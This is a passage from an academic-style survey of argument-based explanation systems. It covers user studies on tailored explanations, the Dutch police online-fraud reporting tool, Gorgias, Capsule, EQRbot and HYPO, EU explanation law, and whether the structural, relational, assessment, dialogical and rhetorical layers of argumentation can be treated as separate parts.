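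People rated the more interactive versions significantly higher on three measures, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for explanation quality was 4.17 against 3.92, for the system's effectiveness 4.11 against 3.91, and for trust 4.05 against 3.86. Effectiveness here means that people felt the system helped them choose, and the study did not measure whether they chose well. Ratings of whether people understood why the system recommended a hotel hardly differed, at 4.08 and 4.02.

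Only 48% of the people with the extra options used any of them. The choice of text, table or chart had no significant overall effect on the ratings, but it affected what people explored. About half of those with a table or chart opened the option "What was reported?", compared with 3.7% of those with text.

The newest of these experiments measured understanding separately from acceptance. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, had 122 people write about four situations, such as choosing a mobile-phone plan. A program estimated which kinds of information each person emphasized. The participants then read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each with a six-sentence explanation. The sentences were the same for everyone, and only their order changed. After each explanation disappeared, people answered two questions about it:

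| Basis for the order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The reader's own profile | 86.5% |
| The reader's own profile, ordered by a language model | 73.0% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% |
| The average profile of the other participants | 63.9% |

The order based on the reader's own profile did significantly better than each alternative, but it had no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation. An explanation can therefore become easier to understand without becoming more persuasive. The questions tested memory as well as understanding, because people could no longer see the text. The gain over the order based on a stranger's profile was more than 20 percentage points. That is surprisingly large for a change in order alone, so I would want to see a replication before relying on it.

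Two other recent projects focus on persuasion. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) tries to give the person being persuaded realistic personal reasons for their views. Three graduate students each rated 400 dialogues, partly on how clear these reasons were. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) scores how well an argument fits a user's profile separately from how far it changes the user's attitude, which is useful because an argument can fit the profile and still fail to convince the user. The top score for attitude change requires the user to accept the other side's opinion with "no doubt" by the end. Judges base this score on the user's responses, so a false argument could receive it.

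### Persuading people of a wrong decision

The main objection to rhetorical explanation is that it can persuade people to accept a wrong decision. Suppose a patient has emphysema, but nobody has entered r3 in the knowledge base, so the program recommends betablockers. Because the patient values comfort, the program explains that the drug will hardly affect their daily routine. This may be true, and it may persuade a patient who would otherwise have hesitated and asked a doctor.

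None of these experiments tested whether tailoring makes people accept wrong recommendations. Carenini and Moore's program designed every new house to suit its buyer, so a more persuasive argument was probably good for the buyer. But people who read a tailored argument then spent an average of 2 minutes 44 seconds looking at other houses, compared with 3 minutes 37 seconds for those who read an untailored argument and 3 minutes 56 seconds for those who read none. If the new house had been a bad choice, the tailored group would have had less chance to notice.

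Hadoux and colleagues' chatbot argued against each participant's position on whether to keep or abolish university fees, so it was pushing some people away from the better policy, whichever that is. Munduku and Negre also cite studies by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalized explanations made people more satisfied but reduced a measure of how well they decided.

Defenders of tailoring can reply that a program could be limited to true and relevant arguments, which would rule out invented benefits but not misleading omissions. The remark about comfort to the patient with emphysema was true and relevant, but the explanation left out a serious objection. The program should therefore also have to include such objections, identified by logical criteria that the rhetorical component cannot override. Even this would not help if the objection is missing from the knowledge base, as r3 is here.

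Someone also has to enforce the restriction, possibly by building it into the program. Grasso describes a system by Zukerman, Korb and McConachy that searched for "nice" arguments, a compromise between what is justifiable and what persuades. Its settings ranged from "orthodox", which allowed only normatively correct inferences, to "licentious", which allowed anything that made the argument more effective. A hospital could insist on the orthodox setting, but a company selling the drug might prefer the licentious one, and a patient could not tell from the explanation alone which had been used.

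A second program could check that every argument in an explanation belongs to the accepted extension and that no required objection is missing. Wording and emphasis would be harder to check. An explanation could call the same number of side effects "many" or "few", or mention the emphysema in the last line of a long page, and still pass.

Human reviewers could judge these cases by the rules of fair discussion. *Argumentation Theoretical Frameworks for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Demollin, Shaheen and colleagues, 2020) suggests using pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument with ten rules for resolving a disagreement reasonably, in which breaking a rule counts as a fallacy. Reviewers could apply the rules to a sample of explanations, though probably not to every patient conversation.

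Reviewers would also need to know why the program chose each explanation. Methnani and colleagues warn that people can "weaponise" explanations to create too much confidence in a system, and propose letting people challenge the reasons for choosing an explanation. An auditor could then compare what the program told patients with different priorities, which no single patient can do. Methnani and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal with people.

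The most direct safeguard would be to test explanations on wrong decisions before using them. Researchers could give doctors correct and incorrect recommendations, some with tailored explanations and some without, and count how many of each they accept. If tailoring raises acceptance of the incorrect recommendations as much as the correct ones, it only makes the program more persuasive.

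## Rule-based systems that explain themselves by argument

Since September 2019, the Dutch police have had an argument-based system on their website for people who think an online seller has cheated them. People had used it more than 300,000 times by 2024, and researchers have studied its rules, its accuracy and its effect on trust.

### Reporting online fraud to the Dutch police

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year. People used to fill in an ordinary web form and often left out important facts, so analysts had to contact them with questions. A new tool, the *slimme keuzehulp* ("smart choice guide"), asks for the missing facts and then advises people whether to file a report.

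Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, describes how it works:

1. The citizen writes down what happened.
2. The program looks for phrases that reveal basic facts, such as whether the citizen paid. The citizen can correct its mistakes.
3. These facts become axioms in a version of ASPIC+, and the program builds arguments from them.
4. The program asks questions until no further answer could change its advice.
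5. The citizen receives the advice, with a reason if it is not to file a report.

The knowledge base has 43 defeasible rules and 15 facts for the citizen to confirm or deny. Its seven possible conclusions correspond to actions, such as accepting the complaint, treating it as a civil matter, or asking a human expert. The main rule comes from Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. The program uses grounded semantics because police work calls for caution.

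The developers found the rules for fraud fairly easy to write, but the counterarguments were harder. For example, the police normally reject a complaint if the buyer has waited less than five days after the promised delivery date. When the developers extended the tool to attempted fraud, where the buyer becomes suspicious and does not pay, it was unclear whether this objection should still apply. In the relational layer, they had to decide which step the objection attacks. Experts without a background in logic found this difficult, so the developers showed them sets of facts and asked for a verdict on each.

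The team had also tried machine learning, but it did not account for the gaps in people's stories and could not explain its advice well. There was also no good training data, because analysts had often been too busy to ask all the relevant questions.

### When to stop asking

The program's advice is stable if no further answer could change it. A question is relevant if its answer could help make the advice stable. The program asks the relevant question that experts have ranked highest, and it stops when all seven conclusions are stable.

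Borg and Bex give nine simplified rules that show how this works. Six of them concern goods that may never arrive:

- If the seller has not delivered and gave no contact details, the goods will normally not arrive.
- If the seller has not delivered and gave false contact details, the goods will normally not arrive.
- If the seller has not delivered but gave genuine contact details, the goods may still arrive.
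- If the buyer paid, the seller has not delivered and the goods will not arrive, it is normally fraud.
- If the buyer paid and the goods may still arrive, it is normally not fraud.
- If the buyer did not pay, it is normally not fraud.

With these six rules, the conversation can go as follows:

| The citizen's answers so far | Verdict | Could another answer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did not pay | Not fraud | No |
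| Paid, nothing arrived | None yet | Yes |
| Paid, nothing arrived, no contact details | Fraud | No |
| Paid, nothing arrived, some contact details | None yet | Yes |
| Paid, nothing arrived, false contact details | Fraud | No |
| Paid, nothing arrived, genuine contact details | Not fraud | No |

Someone who did not pay therefore gets an answer immediately, without any questions about contact details.

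The other three rules are about fake products, and one of them causes a problem. Under this rule, a case is normally not fraud if the buyer paid and the product does not seem fake, even if no product has arrived. The answer "it does not seem fake" would therefore produce an argument against fraud and a tie, even after the third row of the table, so the program would have to ask whether the product seems fake although the buyer never received it.

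The live system, whose rules differ slightly, avoids some pointless questions by declaring certain answers contradictory. For example, someone who never ordered a package can't have received a fake proof of delivery. These extra contradictions reduce the possible combinations of answers, including those with unanswered questions, from 14,348,907 to 5,443,200.

Checking stability exactly can take too long, so the program uses an approximation. In a test on 160,000 sets of answers, the approximation took 1.7 milliseconds on average. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023), Odekerken explains that it may miss a stable conclusion but never wrongly counts a conclusion as stable. At worst, the program therefore asks an unnecessary question.

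Stability also gives the program a reason for asking a question, which arguments alone do not provide. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, the program can identify the legal rules that led to a question and explain why another question is unnecessary. MYCIN's WHY command could only identify the rules that led to a question.

### What the citizen is told

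The explanations were written by hand rather than generated automatically from the arguments, because they had to suit people with very different reading skills. The developers calculated the smallest sets of answers that would make the conclusion "reject the complaint" stable, and there were few enough sets for people to write an explanation for each. When the program advises someone not to file a report, it finds a set that matches their answers and prints its explanation. For example, it might explain that the case is probably not fraud because the citizen bought from a trusted web shop.

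This is a sensible way to get clear sentences, but the program prints only the first explanation that matches. Suppose someone has bought from a trusted shop and has not waited long enough. If the explanation mentions only the waiting period, they may come back a few days later and get the same advice for a different reason.

Citizens see premises because they supplied them. Borg and Bex suggest that a police analyst could instead receive a summary that refers to whole arguments by name. Their simplified example has 35 preferred extensions, 10 with an argument for fraud and 25 with an argument against it, so listing them would help neither the citizen nor the analyst. Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government* reports that Esther Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral research similarly found that the same information cannot serve citizens, regulators and journalists.

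A citizen can correct the facts the tool uses but cannot dispute its rules. The safeguard is outside the argument system, since anyone can ignore the tool's advice and file a report, and the police process every report. As of its last update in November 2025, the tool's entry in the Algorithm Register listed it as in use.

Police analysts agree with the tool's advice on about 85% of the reports that people file. This is fairly good evidence that the advice is accurate, because the analysts usually decide independently. Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) observed police staff for 45 hours, interviewed 12 of them, and found that the staff valued the structured data but ignored the algorithm's advice when assessing fraud. Some disagreements arise because analysts have newer information, for instance that a shop turned out to be fraudulent.

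The 85% figure leaves out people who followed the advice not to file. If the tool wrongly discourages a victim, no analyst sees the case. Users rated the tool 4.3 out of 5 on average, but the poll appeared right after they used it, when they could not yet know whether the advice was right.

### Do the explanations raise trust?

*Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021) describes two survey experiments in which researchers at Utrecht University tested explanations with a mock version of the tool. The 1,722 participants across both experiments tried to report an online fraud, and all received the same recommendation. They then saw an explanation that depended on their randomly assigned group, and decided whether to file a report.

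The first experiment, with 717 people, compared three explanations. A procedural explanation describes how the system reaches its recommendations, a rationale explanation gives the reasons for a particular recommendation, and a combined explanation does both. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation, with little difference between them. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested the effect of also telling people what they could do to get the result they wanted. This increased trust a little further.

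*Increasing trust in the police* (2021), an announcement from the same research project, ALGOPOL, gives a different impression. It reports that reasons for the specific decision had a substantial effect and procedural information only a small one. At the police's request, Nieuwenhuizen then rewrote all the texts that advise people not to file.

The announcement also compares the experiment with real use of the old texts, where 72% of users who received this advice filed a report anyway. In the experiment, only 9.4% of those who read reasons for the decision did so. This difference cannot measure the effect of the new texts, because the real users had often lost money, unlike the participants.

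Even the controlled comparisons provide limited support for argument-based explanation. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), the published account of the two experiments, suggests that people may trust a recommendation more because the government made an effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. Because everyone received the same recommendation, the experiments also could not show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

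Explanations can mislead people. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. In their own study, which used a mock system for predicting crime, explanations did not increase police officers' trust in the system. The officers trusted recommendations that agreed with their own judgment. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), another study of predictive policing, included 12 retired Dutch police officers among its participants. Neither text, pictures nor a combination of the two helped participants match their trust to the system's reliability. Neither policing system was argument-based, so these results show only that findings about citizens may not carry over to professionals.

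### Gorgias: preferences with reasons

Gorgias, which Kakas and Moraitis introduced in 2003, writes preferences as rules with conditions of their own, so an argument can include the reason for a ranking. The choice between the two blood pressure drugs might look like this, for a patient without emphysema:

- **r1:** If the patient has hypertension, prescribe diuretics.
- **r2:** If the patient has hypertension, prescribe betablockers.
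- **p1:** Normally, r1 is stronger than r2.
- **p2:** If the patient has gout, r2 is stronger than r1.
- **c1:** p2 is stronger than p1.

The winning argument consists of r1 and p1 for a patient without gout, and of r2, p2 and c1 for a patient with gout. The explanation for the patient with gout therefore includes the condition, which a doctor needs to know about because diuretics can bring on an attack. Without any priority rules, Gorgias would find an admissible argument for each drug and return both as options.

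*Gorgias: Applying Argumentation* (Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis, 2019) describes several applications, including MEDICA, which decides how much of a patient's medical record someone may see. The decision depends on who is asking, why they want access, and what authorization they have, such as the patient's written consent. Rules about priorities suit the law well because it has general rules with exceptions, and some of those exceptions have exceptions.

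The method for building these applications also avoids the difficulty the Dutch police had with counterarguments. Developers describe a general situation and ask an expert which options are acceptable. They then add a detail and ask whether it changes the expert's preference. Software turns the answers into rules and priorities, so the expert never has to decide which part of an argument an objection attacks.

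Gorgias covers the structural, relational and assessment layers thoroughly. It has no dialogue protocol or model of the audience. Someone who disagrees can change a fact and run the program again, but a separate program has to manage any conversation.

### Clinical systems: Capsule and EQRbot

In the 1990s, doctors tested Capsule, an argument-based prescribing program for general practitioners. It collected arguments for and against each suitable drug, based on factors such as effectiveness, side effects and cost, then ranked the drugs by the balance of arguments. This is simpler than Dung's method because the arguments count for or against a drug and do not attack one another.

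Robert Walton and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of Computer Support for Prescribing (CAPSULE) Using Simulated Cases*, tested it on 42 general practitioners from Oxfordshire. The doctors prescribed for 36 simulated patients based on real consultations, with three levels of help. The researchers counted how often a doctor overlooked a cheaper drug that was equally effective, and scored how closely the prescriptions matched the recommendations of experts:

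| Help for the doctor | Cheaper drug overlooked (median) | Prescribing score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list of drugs | 50% | 6.0 |
| List of suggested drugs | 36% | 6.8 |
| List of suggested drugs, with explanations available | 35% | 6.7 |

The suggestions clearly helped, but making explanations available added almost nothing. Explanations may still be useful, since the doctors did not have to read them and the study measured what they prescribed, not whether they understood the reasons or could spot a bad suggestion. Still, the trial can serve as a warning that a system that gives arguments may improve decisions for other reasons.

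*EQRbot: A Chatbot Delivering EQR Argument-Based Explanations* (Castagna et al., 2023) describes a more recent system that gives conversation a much larger role. EQRbot uses the reasoning engine of CONSULT, a project to help stroke patients manage their own treatment with data from health sensors, medical records and clinical guidelines. The engine finds an acceptable recommendation, and the chatbot sends it to the patient as a personalized message on Telegram.

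The explanation follows an argument scheme based on the Explanation–Question–Response pattern. Its premises include the facts about the patient and the grounds for the treatment, and the patient can ask for more information about them. This serves a patient with a specific question better than a fixed text does. But asking for the grounds of a recommendation does not dispute it, and the patient's questions alone do not change what the engine recommends. Castagna and colleagues compared EQRbot with an earlier version and with other argument-based chatbots, but this comparison does not show whether patients understand their treatment better.

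Some later clinical work replaces the handwritten rules with a language model. In *ArgMed-Agents* (2024), Hong and colleagues had language models propose treatments and criticize them using argument schemes for clinical discussion. A conventional solver then selected a coherent set of arguments from the resulting graph. This saves experts from writing the rules, but the explanation is only as reliable as the model's medical claims. The solver can check whether the arguments fit together, but it can't check whether a drug is dangerous for someone with emphysema.

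### Arguing from earlier cases

HYPO, a legal system that Rissland and Ashley developed in the 1980s, argues from precedents. It deals with American disputes over trade secrets and compares cases along dimensions, such as how many outsiders knew the secret. An argument has three steps:

1. One side cites a similar case that it would like the court to follow.
2. The other side points out differences between the two cases, or cites a case with the opposite result.
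3. The first side replies.

HYPO produces arguments for both sides of a case but does not decide who wins. This suits a lawyer preparing for trial, because the court makes that decision. HYPO can also vary the facts and show how the arguments would change. Odekerken notes that this is useful because a lawyer may not know all the facts in advance and can find out which ones to ask the client about.

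The Dutch police have developed a system that combines precedents with rules and reaches a verdict. It helps analysts decide whether a suspicious web shop is fraudulent or merely has a delivery problem. The law has no precise rule for this, so analysts rely on experience.

The program first uses argumentation to establish facts about the shop. Suppose it finds a trustmark logo on the website, but the organization behind the trustmark has no record of the shop. This gives an argument that the logo is fake. An analyst who looks at the page may see that the image is not a trustmark logo, and adding this observation defeats the argument.

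The program then compares the shop with earlier ones that analysts judged. It classifies the shop as fraudulent if its facts are at least as bad as those of a shop judged fraudulent, and as honest if they are at least as good as those of a shop judged honest. Otherwise it leaves the case undecided.

The analyst can overrule the program's findings, and the program then recalculates its advice. It also shows which unchecked facts could change the verdict. The developers wanted to prevent analysts from accepting the advice without thinking, because the police may act on it by taking a shop offline or putting it on a list of trusted sellers.

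### The systems compared

All the systems build some kind of argument, but they differ most in what happens after that:

| System | Structural | Relational | Assessment | Dialogical | Rhetorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police fraud tool | Defeasible rules | Attacks between arguments | Grounded semantics | Asks questions; the citizen can correct facts but cannot dispute the rules | Handwritten texts for citizens |
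| Police web shop system | Rules and precedents | Attacks and comparisons with earlier shops | Accepted facts, then precedents | The analyst can correct the facts | Left out |
| Gorgias | Rules, including rules about priorities | Attacks settled by priorities | Admissible sets | Left out | Left out |
| Capsule | Reasons for and against each drug | Reasons count for or against a drug, with no attacks between them | Balance of reasons | Explanations on request | Left out |
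| EQRbot | Argument scheme | Attacks in the reasoning engine | Acceptable recommendations | Follow-up questions | Personalized messages |
| HYPO | Comparisons with precedents | Differences and opposing precedents | Left to the court | Plays both sides | Left out |

The rhetorical layer is the least developed. Where it exists, it mostly affects wording and presentation, and none of these systems has a detailed model of what its audience believes and values. This may be an advantage for the police, who want to discourage hopeless reports without dissuading victims from filing justified ones.

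### What EU law asks of an explanation

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but does not require the explanation to be an argument. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company cannot just hand over a complex formula and must explain intelligibly how it actually used the person's data. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make using certain high-risk AI systems, and requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the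 Digital Omnibus, which came into force that month, had postponed the duties for the relevant high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86's date has moved too, because it is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, but it depends on the same high-risk category and may have little practical effect before then. Explaining the logic and main elements of a decision involves the structural and assessment layers, and the relational layer if an objection affected the result. Making the explanation meaningful to the person involves the rhetorical layer. The GDPR also gives people a right to contest many fully automated decisions, which involves the dialogical layer and requires somebody with the power to change the result.

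## Whether the layers can be separated

We can match a legal duty or a piece of software to particular layers only if we can tell the layers apart. Other researchers have divided argument differently, and they disagree about which layers depend on which.

### Other ways of dividing argument

Prakken and Sartor (2002), in *The Role of Logic in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, use four layers:

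- **Logical:** constructing an argument
- **Dialectical:** comparing and assessing conflicting arguments
- **Procedural:** regulating the process of argument
- **Strategic:** arguing persuasively

They hold that each layer presupposes the ones before it. The information is fixed in the first two layers, while in the last two the participants add to it during a dispute. A program can therefore compute {A1, A3} from its stored rules with only the logical and dialectical layers, but it needs a procedural layer to let a doctor contribute A4.

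Gordon's *An Overview of the Carneades Argumentation Support System* uses three layers, inspired by Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric. The dialectical layer covers both assessing arguments and the protocols for discussing them. The rhetorical layer includes clear wording and diagrams that help an audience understand, as well as ways of winning a dispute, so explanation fits better in it than in a layer defined only by persuasion.

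*Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) summarizes how Bentahar, Moulin and Bélanger sort models of argument into three types. Monological models describe an argument's internal structure, dialogical models describe how arguments relate in an exchange, and rhetorical models describe persuasion. Bench-Capon and colleagues organize their history of legal argument around the three tasks of generating, evaluating and using arguments.

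| Five layers | Four layers (Prakken and Sartor) | Three layers (Gordon) | Three types (Bentahar and others) | Three tasks (Bench-Capon and others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Logical | Logical | Monological | Generation |
| Relational | Logical and dialectical | Dialectical | Dialogical | Evaluation |
| Assessment | Dialectical | Dialectical | No separate type | Evaluation |
| Dialogical | Procedural | Dialectical | Dialogical | Use |
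| Rhetorical | Strategic | Rhetorical | Rhetorical | No separate task |

The matches are approximate. The relational layer has two entries in the second column because Prakken's earlier version of the four layers defined contradiction in the logical layer and defeat in the dialectical one.

Gordon cares more about which tasks depend on the results of others than about which layer a task belongs to. Burden of proof is a good example. In Dung's frameworks, an argument that nobody attacks is acceptable, but in most dialogues whoever makes a claim has to support it, so an unsupported claim is not acceptable. This is why a doctor can cast doubt on the emphysema premise by asking "why?", even when nothing attacks it.

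### The case for separation

The argument for treating the layers as separate parts has three premises:

1. Each layer needs only the results of the layers before it.
2. A developer can therefore replace the method used in one layer and leave the others alone.
3. An error in one layer shows up in that layer's results, so a tester can find it by checking the layers in order.

Dung's method is the best evidence for the first premise, because a semantics needs only the graph. The second also looks plausible, since a program can apply either grounded or preferred semantics to the same graph. The copyright case supports the third, since checking the extensions and then the graph revealed a suspect arrow.

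Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, count this modularity as an advantage of argumentation over many older logics for reasoning with exceptions, but their results are the strongest evidence against the second premise.

Atkinson and colleagues never claimed that the layers were independent. They note that a protocol may allow a move only if it attacks an earlier argument, so the dialogical layer has to draw on the structural and relational layers. This still fits the first premise because a later layer depends on earlier ones, whereas it would be more damaging if an earlier layer depended on a later one.

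### When a dialogue turns a statement into an argument

Lodder (1999) gives an example of such a dependence in *DiaLaw*, which presents a computer model in which two players try to justify a legal claim. Lodder uses the model to reconstruct a dialogue by Bench-Capon about whether a man called John should get sickness benefit.

Player A claims that John should get no benefit because he is lazy. Player B accepts that John is lazy, but A cannot defend the rule that lazy people should get no benefit and withdraws it. A then cites a statute under which people who are fit for work get no benefit, and argues that John is fit because A saw him gardening. B replies that "fit for work" means fit for suitable work, and that gardening is not suitable work for John. When A asks why, B answers, "John is a University Lecturer." A then gives up the original claim.

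B never states a rule that connects being a lecturer with gardening. Lodder calls B's answer a procedural argument, because only its place in the dialogue makes it an argument. The opening claim is at level 0, and each time a player questions a statement, the dialogue moves one level deeper. If a player claims a statement at one level and then claims a second statement at the next level, directed at the first, the second is a procedural argument for the first.

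Lodder concludes that the procedural layer cannot depend entirely on the logical one. If it did, every argument would have to be logically compelling, and a model would leave out much of how people convince each other. In Lodder's revised diagram, the procedural and strategic layers still build on the lower layers when the players use logical arguments, but they also contain arguments of their own.

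A defender of the original order can reply that B's answer is an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. The missing premise is something like "gardening is normally not suitable work for a university lecturer". Adding it as a defeasible rule turns the answer into an ordinary argument that A can rebut or undercut. The argument doesn't have to be logically compelling, since defeasible rules have exceptions.

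The two sides also use the word "argument" differently. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken distinguishes statements from inferential structures, which join premises to a conclusion. "SUVs are very safe, safety is very important to us" and "We should buy an SUV" may be separate nodes in a graph, but together they form a single inferential structure. Similarly, "John is a University Lecturer" is only a premise until it is joined to a conclusion.

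This reply works for the finished argument, but readers still need the dialogue to find its conclusion. Suppose a doctor says, "The patient drives a bus." If the question was "Why not diuretics?", the doctor probably means that the patient can't keep stopping to use a toilet. If it was "Why not betablockers?", the doctor probably means that the drug might make the patient tired at the wheel. The same statement supports opposite choices, and only the preceding question shows which one the doctor is defending.

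Prakken and Sartor's order therefore suits a program that builds all its arguments from stored rules, but one that takes arguments from people has to consult the dialogue before it can construct them.

Adding the missing rule also does little for the listener. Lodder observes that someone who questions the step from statement A to statement B already knows that A is meant to support B, and would learn more from further evidence than from "if A, then B".

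### The married bachelor

In Caminada and Amgoud's example, another John wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He also often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under two strict rules, John has a wife if he is married and does not have one if he is a bachelor.

In one argumentation system, an argument can rebut any conclusion that depends on a defeasible rule. The arguments that John has a wife and that he has none therefore attack each other. But nothing attacks the shorter arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor, so the grounded extension contains both. The system concludes that John is both married and a bachelor, and leaves open whether he has a wife.

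Caminada (2017), in *Rationality Postulates*, shows that ASPIC+'s ban on attacking strict conclusions makes the result even worse with these rules. The ban leaves no attacks at all, so the program's conclusions also include both that John has a wife and that he does not.

Caminada and Amgoud propose three requirements, which they call rationality postulates:

- **Direct consistency:** the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
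- **Closure:** the accepted conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
- **Indirect consistency:** applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions never produces a contradiction.

The first version of the example satisfies direct consistency but violates the other two postulates. This matters for explanation because people draw further conclusions from a program's output. A user who reads that John is married will infer that he has a wife, and one who reads that he is a bachelor will infer that he does not.

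### Why the repair depends on the semantics

Part of the repair is to add the transposed versions of each strict rule. A transposed version replaces one of the rule's conditions with the negation of the rule's conclusion, and concludes the negation of that condition. For John, the new rules are "if he has no wife, he is not married" and "if he has a wife, he is not a bachelor".

With the new rules, each side can attack the other's claim about whether John is married. Grounded semantics then correctly accepts neither "married" nor "bachelor". But if a developer switches the original system to preferred semantics and changes nothing else, one of the extensions contains both again. The argument for "married" defeats the new argument for "not married", and the argument for "bachelor" defends itself in the same way, so both can be accepted together. Neither conclusion is in every extension, so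 the error affects only programs that display or act on a single extension.

Forbidding attacks on strict conclusions prevents this, because the arguments for "married" and "bachelor" can then no longer strike back. Caminada lists the combinations known to satisfy all three postulates. All of them require strict rules that do not contradict one another and that include their transposed versions:

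| What a rebuttal can attack | Ranking of the defeasible rules | Safe semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conclusion of a defeasible rule | None, or a partial ranking | Grounded, preferred and others based on complete extensions |
| Any conclusion that depends on a defeasible rule | None, or a ranking that compares every pair of rules | Grounded only |

A developer can freely replace the semantics in the first row but not in the second, so the second premise of the case for separation is false as stated.

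The prescribing case has the same weakness. One way to make the two drugs incompatible was to add the strict rules *d → ¬b* and *b → ¬d*, which are transpositions of each other. Suppose a developer enters only the first rule, A4 has removed A3, and A2 is stronger than A1 because r2 ranks above r1. The first rule extends A1 to the conclusion *¬b*. This longer argument attacks A2 but is too weak to defeat it, and A2 cannot attack back because *¬b* comes from a strict step. The program therefore accepts A1, its extension and A2, and recommends giving diuretics, not giving betablockers, and giving betablockers.

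A tester who checked this program one layer at a time could miss the error, because each argument applies the stored rules correctly, each attack and defeat fits its definition, and the extension is correct for the graph. The missing rule becomes obvious only when someone looks at the conclusions together.

A fault in one layer can also show up in another. In one of Caminada's examples, John says that a cup of coffee contains sugar, Mary says that it does not, and a forecaster predicts rain. If the strict rules include all of classical logic, the contradiction about the sugar yields an argument that it will not rain. A program using grounded semantics then no longer accepts the forecast. Under preferred semantics it still does, but not if John and Mary each add that they are unreliable. A user would see only that the program no longer accepted the forecast, although the fault lies in the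 logic used to build the arguments.

### The cost for dialogue

Forbidding attacks on strict conclusions also makes some ordinary objections impossible to state. In Caminada's example, John says Bob will attend two conferences because he has papers accepted at both. Mary replies that Bob's £1,000 budget covers only one foreign trip.

Mary cannot attack the conclusion "Bob will attend both conferences" because it follows strictly from "Bob will attend the first" and "Bob will attend the second". She has to argue that Bob will miss one particular conference because he is going to the other, even though she doesn't know which he will choose. A doctor who knows only that two drugs are dangerous together would have the same difficulty.

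If Mary's objection is allowed, only grounded semantics is safe. Under preferred semantics, for example, when three people want to ride a two-seat tandem, allowing such attacks produces an extension in which all three ride it. Caminada notes that grounded semantics tends to give very cautious results. The choice of which attacks to allow therefore restricts both what people can say and how the program can assess it.

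One possible solution is to let one argument attack several conclusions jointly, as in the work on deductive support. Caminada reports that Heyninck and Straßer did this in 2017, and that theirs was the first system he knew of to satisfy all the postulates while combining classical logic, defeasible rules and preferences.

Defenders of separation can treat the postulates as conditions that any combination of parts must meet. Arieli, Borg and Straßer study such conditions so that designers can "plug-in" existing systems as they need them. This is a reasonable reply, but defenders who make it give up the claim that a developer can replace a part without considering the rest. Caminada and Wu, in *On the Limitations of Abstract Argumentation*, warn that researchers tend to overlook these problems when they study graphs without looking inside the arguments.

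A program doesn't need a separate graph. In *Relating ways to instantiate abstract argumentation frameworks*, Prakken (2013) reformulates ASPIC+ so that it gives equivalent results without first generating a graph, and suggests that this may produce more natural explanations. A layered explanation can therefore describe a program correctly even if the program's code has no parts that match the layers.

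### When the audience affects acceptance

In value-based frameworks, the audience's ranking of values can decide which drug the program recommends. The program therefore needs information about the audience before it can assess the arguments, even though Prakken and Sartor make persuasion the last layer.

One reply is that the ranking of values was never purely rhetorical. Atkinson and colleagues mention the audience's values in the rhetorical layer, but they also count value-based rankings among the preferences in the relational layer. Such a ranking is an input to the decision, unlike the wording of an explanation.

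Modgil replies in *Revisiting Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* that developers can express many of the relations researchers have added to Dung's frameworks as ordinary statements in a knowledge base, and then build a plain Dung framework from it. In the prescribing case, "this patient puts comfort before cost" would become one of these statements. The semantics would then need no information about the audience, and a doctor could challenge the statement like any other premise.

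Moving the patient's values into the knowledge base restores the order of the layers for values, but a speaker's goals can still influence how cautiously the speaker assesses arguments. When A1 and A2 tie, a company that sells betablockers could choose credulous acceptance and report that its drug is acceptable. A hospital that used sceptical acceptance would report that neither drug had won. Both would use the same knowledge base, so it would not show that the company chose the test to suit its product.

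### The layers as a checklist

Even where the layers depend on one another, they remain useful for checking an explanation, because an explanation that is good by the standards of one layer can be poor by those of another. Prakken compares an argument that goes from *p* to *q* in one step with one that goes through an intermediate conclusion, *r*. The shorter argument has fewer steps to attack, but the longer one may persuade an audience that accepts both small steps but not the large one.

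An explanation may be hard to challenge because it contains little information. "Emphysema, so no betablockers" gives a critic little to dispute. Adding that emphysema obstructs the airways and that betablockers can narrow them further exposes more to criticism, but also helps a patient understand the danger. Prakken (2024) notes in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength* that many decision-makers give as few reasons as possible to reduce the chance of a successful appeal.

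Prakken recommends defining logical, dialectical and rhetorical strength separately before combining them, and criticizes an evaluation of the Debater system for not separating them. Twenty people rated whether the first speaker gave "a decent performance", but it is unclear whether they were judging logic, defense against objections, or persuasiveness. A hospital that asked doctors whether an explanation was "good" would not know which of these they were judging either. The hospital could instead ask whether the reasons support the recommendation, whether the explanation answers the main objection, and whether the patient understood it.

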